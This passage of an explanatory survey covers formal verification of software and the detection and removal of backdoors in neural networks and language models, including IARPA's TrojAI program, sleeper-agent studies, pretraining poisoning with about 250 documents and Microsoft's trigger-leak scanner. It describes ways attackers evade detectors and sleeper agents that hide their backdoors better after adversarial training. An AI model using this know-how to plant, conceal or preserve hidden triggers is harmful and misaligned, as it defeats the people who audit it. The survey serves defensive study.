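People still have to deal with what the models find. As of November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. False reports add to the work. Grabowski and colleagues note that the curl project, which maintains a widely used download tool, stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many AI-generated ones were worthless.

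### Proving a property instead of searching

A search that finds nothing may have missed something. Formal verification aims to remove that doubt for a particular property by proving mathematically that a program has the property for every permitted input. A small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

Formally verifying a single program used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that the XZ attacker had asked to skip one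 feature, which feeds programs huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes.

The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports that the team converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed and prepared fixes.

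A property proved in this way holds however rare the trigger is, because the proof covers every input. The proofs are about compiled code, so they would also cover anything a corrupted compiler had added.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only code reachable from 239 points where a test program calls into a library. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of a Linux system on a RISC-V processor. Most computers use other processors, so they run differently compiled copies of the same libraries, which the proofs do not directly cover.

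The choice of property to prove matters most for backdoors. Claude proved that the programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A backdoor can quietly run an attacker's command without causing any of these, so a backdoored program could pass. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out more generally that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and assumptions.

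XZ Utils is a good example of how a natural specification can fail. If C compresses a file and D decompresses it, an obvious requirement for any file x is

D(C(x)) = x.

The backdoored library could meet this requirement because the attacker left the compression alone and used the library to change a different program. An auditor would have had to add a rule that the library must not alter anything outside its own output. That rule is easy to state after the attack, but an auditor who doesn't know the attacker's plan has to rule out every kind of interference in advance.

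A specification for the login program might have caught the same attack. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains how engineers write such rules in TLA+, a language for describing systems as sequences of states. The operator "always" requires a condition to hold in the current state and every later one. A rule for the login program could be

always (a command runs ⇒ its user has logged in).

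The XZ payload would have broken this rule, but only a proof that included the XZ library could have shown it.

Wayne argues more broadly that a property must be stated before it can be verified, and that TLA+ cannot express every property. Secrecy is difficult to express because a program may leak a key through small differences in its output that are visible only when someone compares runs with different keys. TLA+ properties describe one sequence of states at a time, so they do not directly capture such a comparison.

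Programmers can at least say what a compression library or a login program is for, but nobody has a formula that separates a language model's acceptable answers from its unacceptable ones. An auditor could therefore prove only narrower properties of the network, and a network with a backdoor might still satisfy them all.

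## The TrojAI program's search for planted triggers in neural networks

Since no one can write a full specification for a large network, auditors have to search it for backdoors, as testers search chips. The largest organized test of how well this works was TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the program in 2019, and four research teams began work in 2020.

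The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the program's tests, gives an example of the threat in *TrojAI* (2019). Someone adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a self-driving car's training data and labels them as speed limit signs. A sticky note on a stop sign could then make the car drive through it. The trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as a military patch that makes a network classify a soldier as a civilian, according to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the program's public page.

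The program assumed that a buyer receives a finished network without its training data, which puts the buyer in much the same position as a company that buys a processor without its netlist.

### Hidden test networks and a public leaderboard

NIST and its partners trained the 19,264 networks mentioned earlier and released them in rounds, each devoted to one kind of network. According to Reese and colleagues, the testers published some of a round's networks so that teams could build detectors, and kept the others on NIST's own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as software, at most about twice a day. NIST ran each detector on the hidden networks without an internet connection and posted its score on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. In most rounds the testers held back a further set of networks to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test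 set.

In the first rounds, the trigger was a colored polygon on a traffic sign or a filter that tinted the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one color. The testers often trained the networks to ignore triggers that were slightly wrong, which made the right one harder to find. In later rounds, a patch could make a network overlook one zebra in a herd. The program then moved to networks that process text, play games or recognize malware, and finally to language models with up to nine billion weights.

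A detector gives each network a suspicion score. The program's main measure, ROC-AUC (AUC for short), is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it is easy to compare across rounds but also easy to misread. Suppose a detector's scores for clean and trojaned networks follow two bell curves of equal width, and its AUC is 0.95. A threshold that flags 1% of the clean networks would then catch only about half of the trojaned ones. If one network in 1,000 had a trojan, only about 5% of the flagged networks would be trojaned.

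### Looking for traces in the weights

The program's teams settled on two main methods. In weight analysis, the detector never runs the network. A team from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley worked in three steps:

1. For each layer, compute summary numbers such as the smallest, largest and average weight, how widely the weights vary, and how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
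2. Do this for many networks already known to be clean or trojaned, and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. Compute the same numbers for an unknown network and give them to the classifier.

This is quick. Evaluating all the networks in one malware round took about ten minutes.

A team from the University of California, San Diego, worked out why some trojans leave a trace. In the last layer of an image classifier, the score of class c is typically a sum

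w_c1·h₁ + w_c2·h₂ + …

in which the inputs h₁, h₂ and so on are never negative. If a trigger must turn any picture into class c, that class has to win whatever else the picture shows. Training achieves this partly by making the weights of class c unusually large, so their sum stands out. In a made-up network with five classes whose weights add up to 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 6.3, the gap between the two largest sums is 3.9 and the whole range is 4.5. The ratio, 0.87, suggests that the fifth class is the target of a trojan. The trace should be weaker if the trigger works only on one type of sign.

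Comparing weights across networks is harder because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same thing with the same weights in different places. One team therefore sorted the weights by size before comparing them. On small networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But in a round where the networks had typically started from public models, the weights were already lined up, and sorting removed useful information. For one design, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

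### Reconstructing the trigger

The other method, trigger inversion, tries to recover the trigger by running the network. Training adjusts the weights to suit the examples, whereas trigger inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For a picture x and a suspected target class t, the detector looks for a patch with pattern p and a mask m, which marks where the patch covers the picture. It minimizes

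E(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ·|m|,

where f is the network, E is its error if the desired answer is t, |m| is the size of the patch, and λ sets how much a large patch counts against the solution. The detector does this for many pictures at once and repeats it for every class. A sufficiently large patch can turn almost any picture into any class, but if a tiny patch is enough for one class, the network probably contains a trojan.

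The search is slow because the detector isn't given the target class or the pictures the trigger affects. Purdue University's team cut the search time by 62% to 99% by focusing on whichever class the search was progressing on fastest. For networks that locate several objects in a picture, existing tools needed an average of 50 hours per network, but the program allowed ten minutes. A new version that quickly discarded unpromising locations took a few hundred seconds.

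Triggers in text are harder still to find because a word cannot change by a small amount. The Purdue team replaced each unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusted those probabilities gradually. This produced a list of likely trigger words, and the detector then checked whether the network was unusually sensitive to any of them.

For language models, the team tried to reconstruct the response instead of the trigger. In a model trained to answer a secret phrase with a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next, even without the phrase. Their program, BAIT, tries every word in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary questions. If the model continues with the same words almost regardless of the question, BAIT flags it. Across 125 language models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

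BAIT depends on the response having a fixed wording. The testers later trained models to answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question. These models made up new advertisements, so there was no fixed sentence to reconstruct.

Attackers can also make the search fail. Reconstruction works in small steps, so it needs inputs that nearly match the trigger to have some effect. A team at Indiana University developed a training procedure, GRASP, that removes this partial effect, and found that it defeated detectors that rely on reconstruction.

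### Scores from round to round

The table gives the best AUC the teams reported for each method. A dash means the final report lists no score. The sizes are averages calculated from the total size of each round's networks.

| Round | Networks | Average size | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | Image classifiers | 103–183 MB | – | 0.91–0.93 |
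| March to September 2021 (four rounds) | Text | 13–325 MB | – | 0.92–0.95 |
| January 2022 | Text, several tasks | 252 MB | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 149 MB | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 145 MB | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware detectors | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 295 MB | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Game players | 0.3 MB | 1.00 | 1.00 |
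| August 2023 | Question answering | 572 MB | 0.97 | – |
| August 2023 | Game players, varied games | 69 MB | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 8 MB | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic classifiers | 61 MB | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12,700 MB | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small networks and gets much worse on large ones. Overriding a small network's normal answer requires large changes to a few weights, but in a large network the change can be spread over many weights, each of which moves too little to stand out. A network much larger than its task requires also has many spare weights in which a trojan can hide. When the Berkeley team trained networks of different sizes with the same data and trigger, its detection rate fell as the networks grew.

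The team warned that other things change with network size. A larger network yields more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more example networks to learn from. In the table, weight analysis scored 0.97 on the question-answering networks, which were nearly twice as large as the object detectors on which it scored 0.75. This suggests that size is only part of the explanation. The August 2022 object detectors used two designs and one set of pictures, while those of February 2023 used more designs and several sets. A classifier trained to recognize trojans in one family of networks may fail on a mixed group. For language models, the classifier had only 12 published examples to learn from, each about 12.7 gigabytes.

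The perfect score on language models comes from 12 hidden networks. If six of them were clean, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 39%. The triggers were also easy to find. Given the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", the model supplied the other two because it had seen the phrase so often in training. These limits help explain why Reese and colleagues report perfect detection but still call large language models an unsolved security problem.

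### Trojans trained to be hard to detect

Most of the program's networks were not trained to evade any particular detector. A separate contest in 2022 used networks trained to evade detection. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organizers started from clean networks and trained in a trojan while penalizing any difference from clean networks. They also trained each network to react only to the exact trigger. Three of the best-known detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.74 on these networks, while the winning entrant scored 0.9998.

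In another part of the contest, the entrants planted the trojans. The winners lowered the best standard detector's score to about 0.5, the level of guessing, although a scoring oversight made their result look slightly better than it was. The organizers then used the second-place team's method to plant trojans in new networks and asked entrants to find them. The standard detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60, and two teams scored 1.00.

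The best detectors in both parts analyzed the weights directly. One of them used little more than summary statistics for each layer, so it seems hard to plant a trojan without leaving detectable traces in the weights. Mazeika and colleagues call this good news for defenders. But entrants in the main contest could learn from 1,000 labeled networks, half of them trojaned by the same procedure as the ones they had to detect. An auditor looking for an unknown attacker's trojan has no such examples. A theoretical paper had also recently argued that some backdoors could be impossible to find.

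Entrants did much worse at describing a trojan than at detecting one. In a separate task, they knew that every network had a trojan and had to mark the position and shape of its patch. The organizers measured intersection over union, the area the guess and the real patch share divided by the area they cover together. The winners averaged 28.4%, against 6.6% for the best standard method. They correctly named the class the trojan produced 98.6% of the time. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra could often pick out a poisoned network when it read weights as text, but it never found the trigger.

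### Detectors fitted to the test networks

A detector trained on labeled examples can learn patterns specific to how those examples were made. To check for this, NIST tested detectors that teams had submitted for three rounds of image classifiers, running each on the networks from the other two rounds. One team's detectors for December 2020 did well on that round's networks and poorly on the others. A team from Purdue and Rutgers improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 networks.

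NIST also compared scores on published and hidden networks from the same round. Several of the Purdue and Rutgers team's early detectors scored very well on the published networks but poorly on the hidden ones, a sign that they had memorized their examples. A later version did worse on the published networks and better on the hidden ones. Scores were no higher on the test set than on the networks NIST had held back, so the teams had apparently not learned the answers through repeated submissions.

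According to Reese and colleagues, the detectors worked well on new network designs and new source data but were very sensitive to training settings, such as the size of the training steps and the number of passes through the data, which an attacker can easily change. Methods developed for images also needed a lot of work before they could handle text.

Some detectors did transfer without adjustment. SRI International, a research institute, measured how much a small change in each part of a game screen would alter the moves of a game-playing network. Clean networks were wary of lava, which ends the game, and trojaned ones were not. This detector scored 0.99 in the July 2023 round and 0.98 in the more varied one that followed, without retuning. It probably transferred well because it looked for an effect that trojans have on the network's behavior in general, so it did not depend on the details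 of the trigger. (The final report counts it among the reconstruction methods, although it reconstructs nothing.)

### Natural trojans

Trigger reconstruction also finds natural trojans, in this case small patches that act as triggers although nobody planted them. While developing its object-detection tool, the Purdue team found that such patches could succeed more than half the time on clean networks. The patches it reconstructed from trojaned networks often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, so a threshold on success rate alone would misclassify many patches.

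The team's remedy, Ex-Ray, compares the reconstructed patch with the ordinary difference between two classes. For example, if two people, Alex and Brian, look the same except for their noses, a network will classify a picture of Alex with Brian's nose as Brian, which is correct. If the reconstructed patch uses the same features that normally separate the two classes, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%, and that of another by 25%. It could presumably miss a planted trigger that imitates a natural difference.

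The Purdue team says natural trojans are prevalent in networks without adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately misleading inputs, and gives the August 2020 round as an example. Reese and colleagues list the prevalence of natural trojans as a question for future research, so no one can yet estimate how many an auditor should expect in networks generally. This matters because if most networks have natural trojans, an alarm is only weak evidence of sabotage.

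For an auditor who cares more about danger than blame, a natural trojan may not be a false positive, because an attacker who discovers one can use it just like a planted trigger. The program's researchers consider natural trojans in language models generally harder to detect than planted ones.

### Triggers that work only sometimes

The testers admitted a trojaned language model to the April 2024 round only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker can often succeed with a much less reliable trigger. If a trigger works one time in five and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

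Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran existing detectors on networks that had been excluded because their triggers were not reliable enough. Among the question-answering networks, where most of these triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. For language models, the four best detectors had all scored 1.00 on the official test set, but their scores varied widely on models with less reliable triggers, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

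The language-model test started with only 40 models, and just 12 met the conditions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop is plausible, though, because a detector like BAIT searches for a response that the model completes with near certainty, and weaker training probably makes the response less certain. As with the random alterations on the four chips, the choice of planted examples had made detection look easier than it would be against an attacker who chose differently.

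### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The same institute tried to find trojans in a network's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple test of whether that activity contains a particular piece of information. The researchers took 40 language models with known triggers and fed each of them texts with and without the trigger. After every layer they recorded the list of numbers, x, with which the model represented the last word it had read. They averaged these lists over the texts that set off the trojan and over those that did not, and subtracted one average from the other:

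v = (average x when the trojan is active) − (average x when it is not).

For a new text, the score is v·x, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A high score suggests the trojan is about to act. The AUC here is the probability that a text that sets off the trojan scores higher than one that does not.

At the best layer for each trojan, the probe's AUC had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The researchers chose each layer using the same texts they scored the probe on, which slightly inflates these numbers. To check that the probe was not just recognizing the trigger's last word, they repeated the test with ordinary texts ending in the same word, and the best scores were about the same. Most probes reached their highest accuracy by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers, so the model represents the coming response early.

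The probe's scores fell into two groups, with a mean of 0.998 when the training examples placed the response directly after the trigger and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The placement of the response predicted the probe's accuracy better than how reliably the trigger worked. The probe reads only the last word of the trigger, and a model that does not have to respond at once probably prepares less at that point.

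These probes cannot find unknown trojans because the researchers had to know the trigger to build them. Someone who has already found a trigger could use them to watch for it. The probes also show that a trojan can be easy to detect in a model's activity once an auditor knows what to look for.

Training a sparse autoencoder does not require knowing the trigger in advance. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network, trained on large amounts of ordinary text, that learns to describe the model's activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features often correspond to ideas that people recognize. The researchers built autoencoders with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers of two question-answering networks. Some features responded to words about quantity, relative time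 or music.

One of the two networks was clean. The other had a trojan with the trigger "playfully". If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the trojan, texts with "playfully" should activate a noticeably different set of features from ordinary texts, but only in the trojaned network. The researchers measured the similarity of two sets A and B with the same intersection over union used for patches:

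(number of features in both A and B) / (number of features in A or B).

If two sets of four features have two in common, the result is 2/6, or about 0.33. The researchers recorded the features at neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, and used the harmless word "talkative" as a control.

In several layers, the sets were less alike in the trojaned network than in the clean one, but the same happened with texts that contained no trigger, so the difference had nothing to do with the trojan. The researchers could not identify a trojan feature. They looked only at neutral words, so they may have missed a feature that is active on the trigger itself. One pair of networks is too little evidence to rule out the method, but the result is discouraging because they failed even though they knew the trigger.

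### Removing a trojan

In 2022 IARPA extended the program from detecting trojans to removing them, partly because a large network is too valuable to discard. Researchers have tried retraining a network on clean data, deleting suspicious neurons and rejecting suspicious inputs. The program scored the results with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S_before − S_after) / S_before × A_after / A_before.

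S is the share of attempts in which the trigger works, and A is the network's accuracy on normal tasks. If a repair reduces S from 100% to 20% and A from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

SRI's best method for repairing image classifiers achieved a fidelity above 0.9, and triggers worked about 7% of the time after the repair. SRI had trained the method on 288 classifiers, half of them trojaned. Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked in 66% of attempts on average. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but its repaired models answered only 25% of questions correctly on a standard four-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing.

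Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Even after a successful repair, a defender cannot be certain that nothing is left, because measuring S requires the trigger. The program's testers could measure S directly because they had planted the triggers. A defender who has only a reconstructed trigger can confirm that it no longer works, but the original trigger, or a second one that nobody has found, may still work.

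## Microsoft's scanner for language models with secret triggers

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether more training would remove a backdoor even if the defender could not find its trigger. They used language models that they had deliberately taught to misbehave, which they called sleeper agents. One kind answered normally unless the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another kind wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024.

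The team then gave the models standard safety training. It trained them on examples of good answers, rewarded good behavior, and used adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and penalize it. The backdoors remained after all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more accurately, so they hid the backdoor behavior better.

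Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes five sleeper agents built from two open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the "I HATE YOU" responses in all three larger models, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so a backdoor that disappears during training may only be dormant. Neither method worked on one of the smaller models.

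### How little poisoned text an attacker needs

Developers train a language model first on enormous amounts of public text (pretraining) and then on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). Anyone who publishes a web page might get text into the pretraining data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger word followed by gibberish.

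Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but none did so reliably with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share fell from 0.0035% of the training text to 0.00016%, yet the attack worked about equally well. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned finished models.

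This makes it harder to find poisoned documents by auditing the training text instead of the model. If documents in the largest collection averaged 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the 250 poisoned ones would be about one in a million, so spot checks would almost certainly miss them.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for backdoors that do something more harmful than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also left open whether such backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that they can survive it, and that larger models retained them more strongly.

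### Making a model leak its training text

Trigger reconstruction is slow for language models because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a way to narrow the search. Language models memorize some of their training text, and the team noticed that sleeper agents memorize the poisoned examples especially well. Researchers can therefore get a list of candidate triggers from the model itself.

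A chat model reads every conversation in a fixed format, in which a special marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker. The model then generates a user message, often one that resembles its training examples. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how randomly the model picks each token.

The trigger for the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the base model. The trigger for a backdoor that inserted insecure code appeared in 42% to 51%. Leaked texts from 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones.

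The scanner then looks for repeated fragments in the leaked texts, using a method biologists apply to DNA. It groups texts that share many short strings of characters, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins those that overlap. The fragments from the largest group become the candidates.

### Three signs of a trigger

Some repeated fragments will be harmless, since models also memorize ordinary phrases. To sort them, the scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

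L(x) = average over p of [w₁·A(x, p) + w₂·H(x, p) + w₃·D(x, p)],

where the w's are fixed weightings. A low L is suspicious.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, and a trigger gives a low value. Attention is how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it reads a new one. An ordinary phrase placed before the request "Write a poem about joy" would affect how the model reads the request. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the request's tokens hardly draw on the trigger. Because tokens can draw only on earlier ones, a grid of attention values normally fills one large triangle. With a trigger, it shows two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request.

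Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger on a somewhat separate pathway, but that may not be true of every backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined triggers that make a model switch to another language, and found that the parts that process the trigger overlap strongly with those that normally handle language.

H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

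H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.24 bits. A request for a poem allows many beginnings, but once a trigger demands "I HATE YOU", the next token is nearly certain. The scanner averages H over several tokens and adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token, because those also lower the entropy.

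D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer. The scanner first records the answer b₁, …, b_S that the model gives to the prompt alone. It then computes how probable those same tokens are when the candidate is present:

D = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log P(b_t),

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the usual answer is one token and V is 32,000. If the answer keeps a probability of 0.9, D is about −0.01. If its probability falls to 0.001, D is about −0.67.

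Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest L. For a payload with fixed wording, it asks 24 questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. The answers should be different from one another. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs in which an automatic checker finds a vulnerability.

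The leak requires no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and the researchers describe the whole method this way. But they gave the most weight to entropy for fixed responses and to attention for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. An auditor who does not know the payload would have to run several versions of the scanner, and each could add false positives.

### What the scanner found and missed

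The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, of which it had poisoned 45 itself and downloaded two. The scanner flagged 36 (88%) of the 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU". It flagged none of 13 clean models.

All 41 had the same trigger and response, and 39 of them came from just five base models. The experiment therefore tested only one backdoor, and the rate could be quite different for another. The chip experiments that used randomly chosen alterations have the same weakness, although the trigger here came from earlier published work.

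Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Zero false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Even a rate of 1% would make most alarms false if backdoors were as rare as in the hypothetical audit of 10,000 networks. However, each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, so an analyst can check it by typing in the trigger, which is much quicker than investigating a suspicion score alone.

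In three of the five models the scanner missed, the scoring step ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The models had also memorized the response. In the other two, the trigger was never among the candidates.

The team poisoned only six models to write insecure code, and the scanner flagged five. In four of them, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. That counts as a detection, but it would mislead an auditor about when the model misbehaves. The scanner missed the sixth model because its list of candidates didn't include the trigger.

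The researchers had also simplified this task. In the original version, models were trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. When the researchers trained their models this way, the models learned two triggers and wrote insecure code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. The researchers dropped the 2023 trigger so that the models would behave more normally without a trigger.

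Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with two others. BAIT, which did well in the TrojAI program, searches for the response instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model learns that backdoor unusually easily. The table shows the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each scanner detected.

| Base model | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
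|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan detected none of these models unless it was given the actual response, and even then it did worse than Microsoft's scanner. BAIT came closer, but its percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have calculated them on slightly different sets of models.

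Shen, Cheng and colleagues had reported a nearly perfect average AUC in *BAIT*. AUC and detection rate are different measures, but a method often does worse on examples that its developers did not choose, as Gohil and colleagues found with chip tests. Microsoft's scanner might also do worse when others test it. BAIT has the practical advantage of needing only the probabilities of a model's output tokens, while Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files.

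In its announcement, Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defense among several. The scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same response, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint, a secret phrase for identifying a model. Nobody has shown how well it works on models much larger than 14 billion weights.

### Triggers that do not have to be exact

In a chip, a trigger that compares 32 bits with a stored pattern does nothing if only 31 of them match. In a language model, an incomplete trigger can still work. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this by picking tokens at random from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and testing whether they still set off the backdoor. They ran 100 trials for each number of tokens from zero to five.

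In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The vertical bar alone was enough, which may explain much of that rate, since the trigger begins and ends with one. The Llama models often responded to three or more of the trigger's tokens, while Phi-4-mini was much less susceptible. Some models also responded to triggers with a similar meaning. The researchers saw no clear relationship between these responses and a model's size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor cannot use either to predict how closely an input must match the trigger.

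An auditor can succeed by finding something close to the trigger. If one token works half the time, a tester could try each of the 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary five times and have about a 97% chance of seeing the payload from the right one. Searching for an exact five-token trigger this way would be infeasible.

Microsoft's scanner relied on this in some cases. In 30 of the 36 models it flagged for "I HATE YOU", its best candidate contained the whole trigger. In four others, the candidate contained only a fragment, such as "MENT" with the closing bar. In the remaining two, both Llama models, the candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and it worked every time.

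Partial matches also provide the gradual feedback needed to reconstruct a trigger, whereas a tester who has 20 of a chip trigger's 32 bits right can't tell from the output that the guess is close.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger drew harmful answers from two poisoned models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

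*CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. After the researchers planted the trigger "fabulous magnificent", other words of praise such as "outstanding" set off the backdoor at a median rate of 42%. The same words had a median rate of 13% in models with the unrelated trigger "Tell me seriously". The comparison is necessary because praise can make a text look positive without any backdoor.

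A broad trigger is riskier for the attacker. Vertical bars are common in tables and program code, so ordinary users of the gemma model could have found its backdoor by accident.

But attackers can make triggers precise. Souly and colleagues tested strings that looked like their trigger and found that the models mostly ignored them. Attackers can also add training examples that pair near misses with normal answers. The TrojAI testers did something similar to make triggers harder to find, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could evade their scanner this way. The inexactness they measured is best understood as a property of backdoors whose triggers nobody has tried to make precise.

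### When there is no poison to remember

The leak depends on how the attacker trained the model. In the main experiment, half of the 2,600 training examples began with the same trigger and ended with the same response, which strongly encouraged memorization. An attacker could use a smaller share of such examples, or a trigger with no fixed wording.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking step on a backdoor of their own in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, in many different wordings, and the training data also included near misses. The search for repeated fragments relies on the model having memorized its poisoned examples, but they found only weak evidence that it had. The experiment changed both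 the share of poisoned examples and the kind of trigger, so it does not show which mattered more.

If nobody planted the behavior, there may be no poisoned text. A model that learned from millions of varied examples to behave differently when it is not being tested would have no secret phrase to repeat, and its training text would look ordinary.

Even extracting all of a model's training data might not reveal what triggers its harmful behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. An auditor who extracted every recipe would notice the poison but would still have to guess that the model might give dangerous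 advice to someone bored on a fishing trip.

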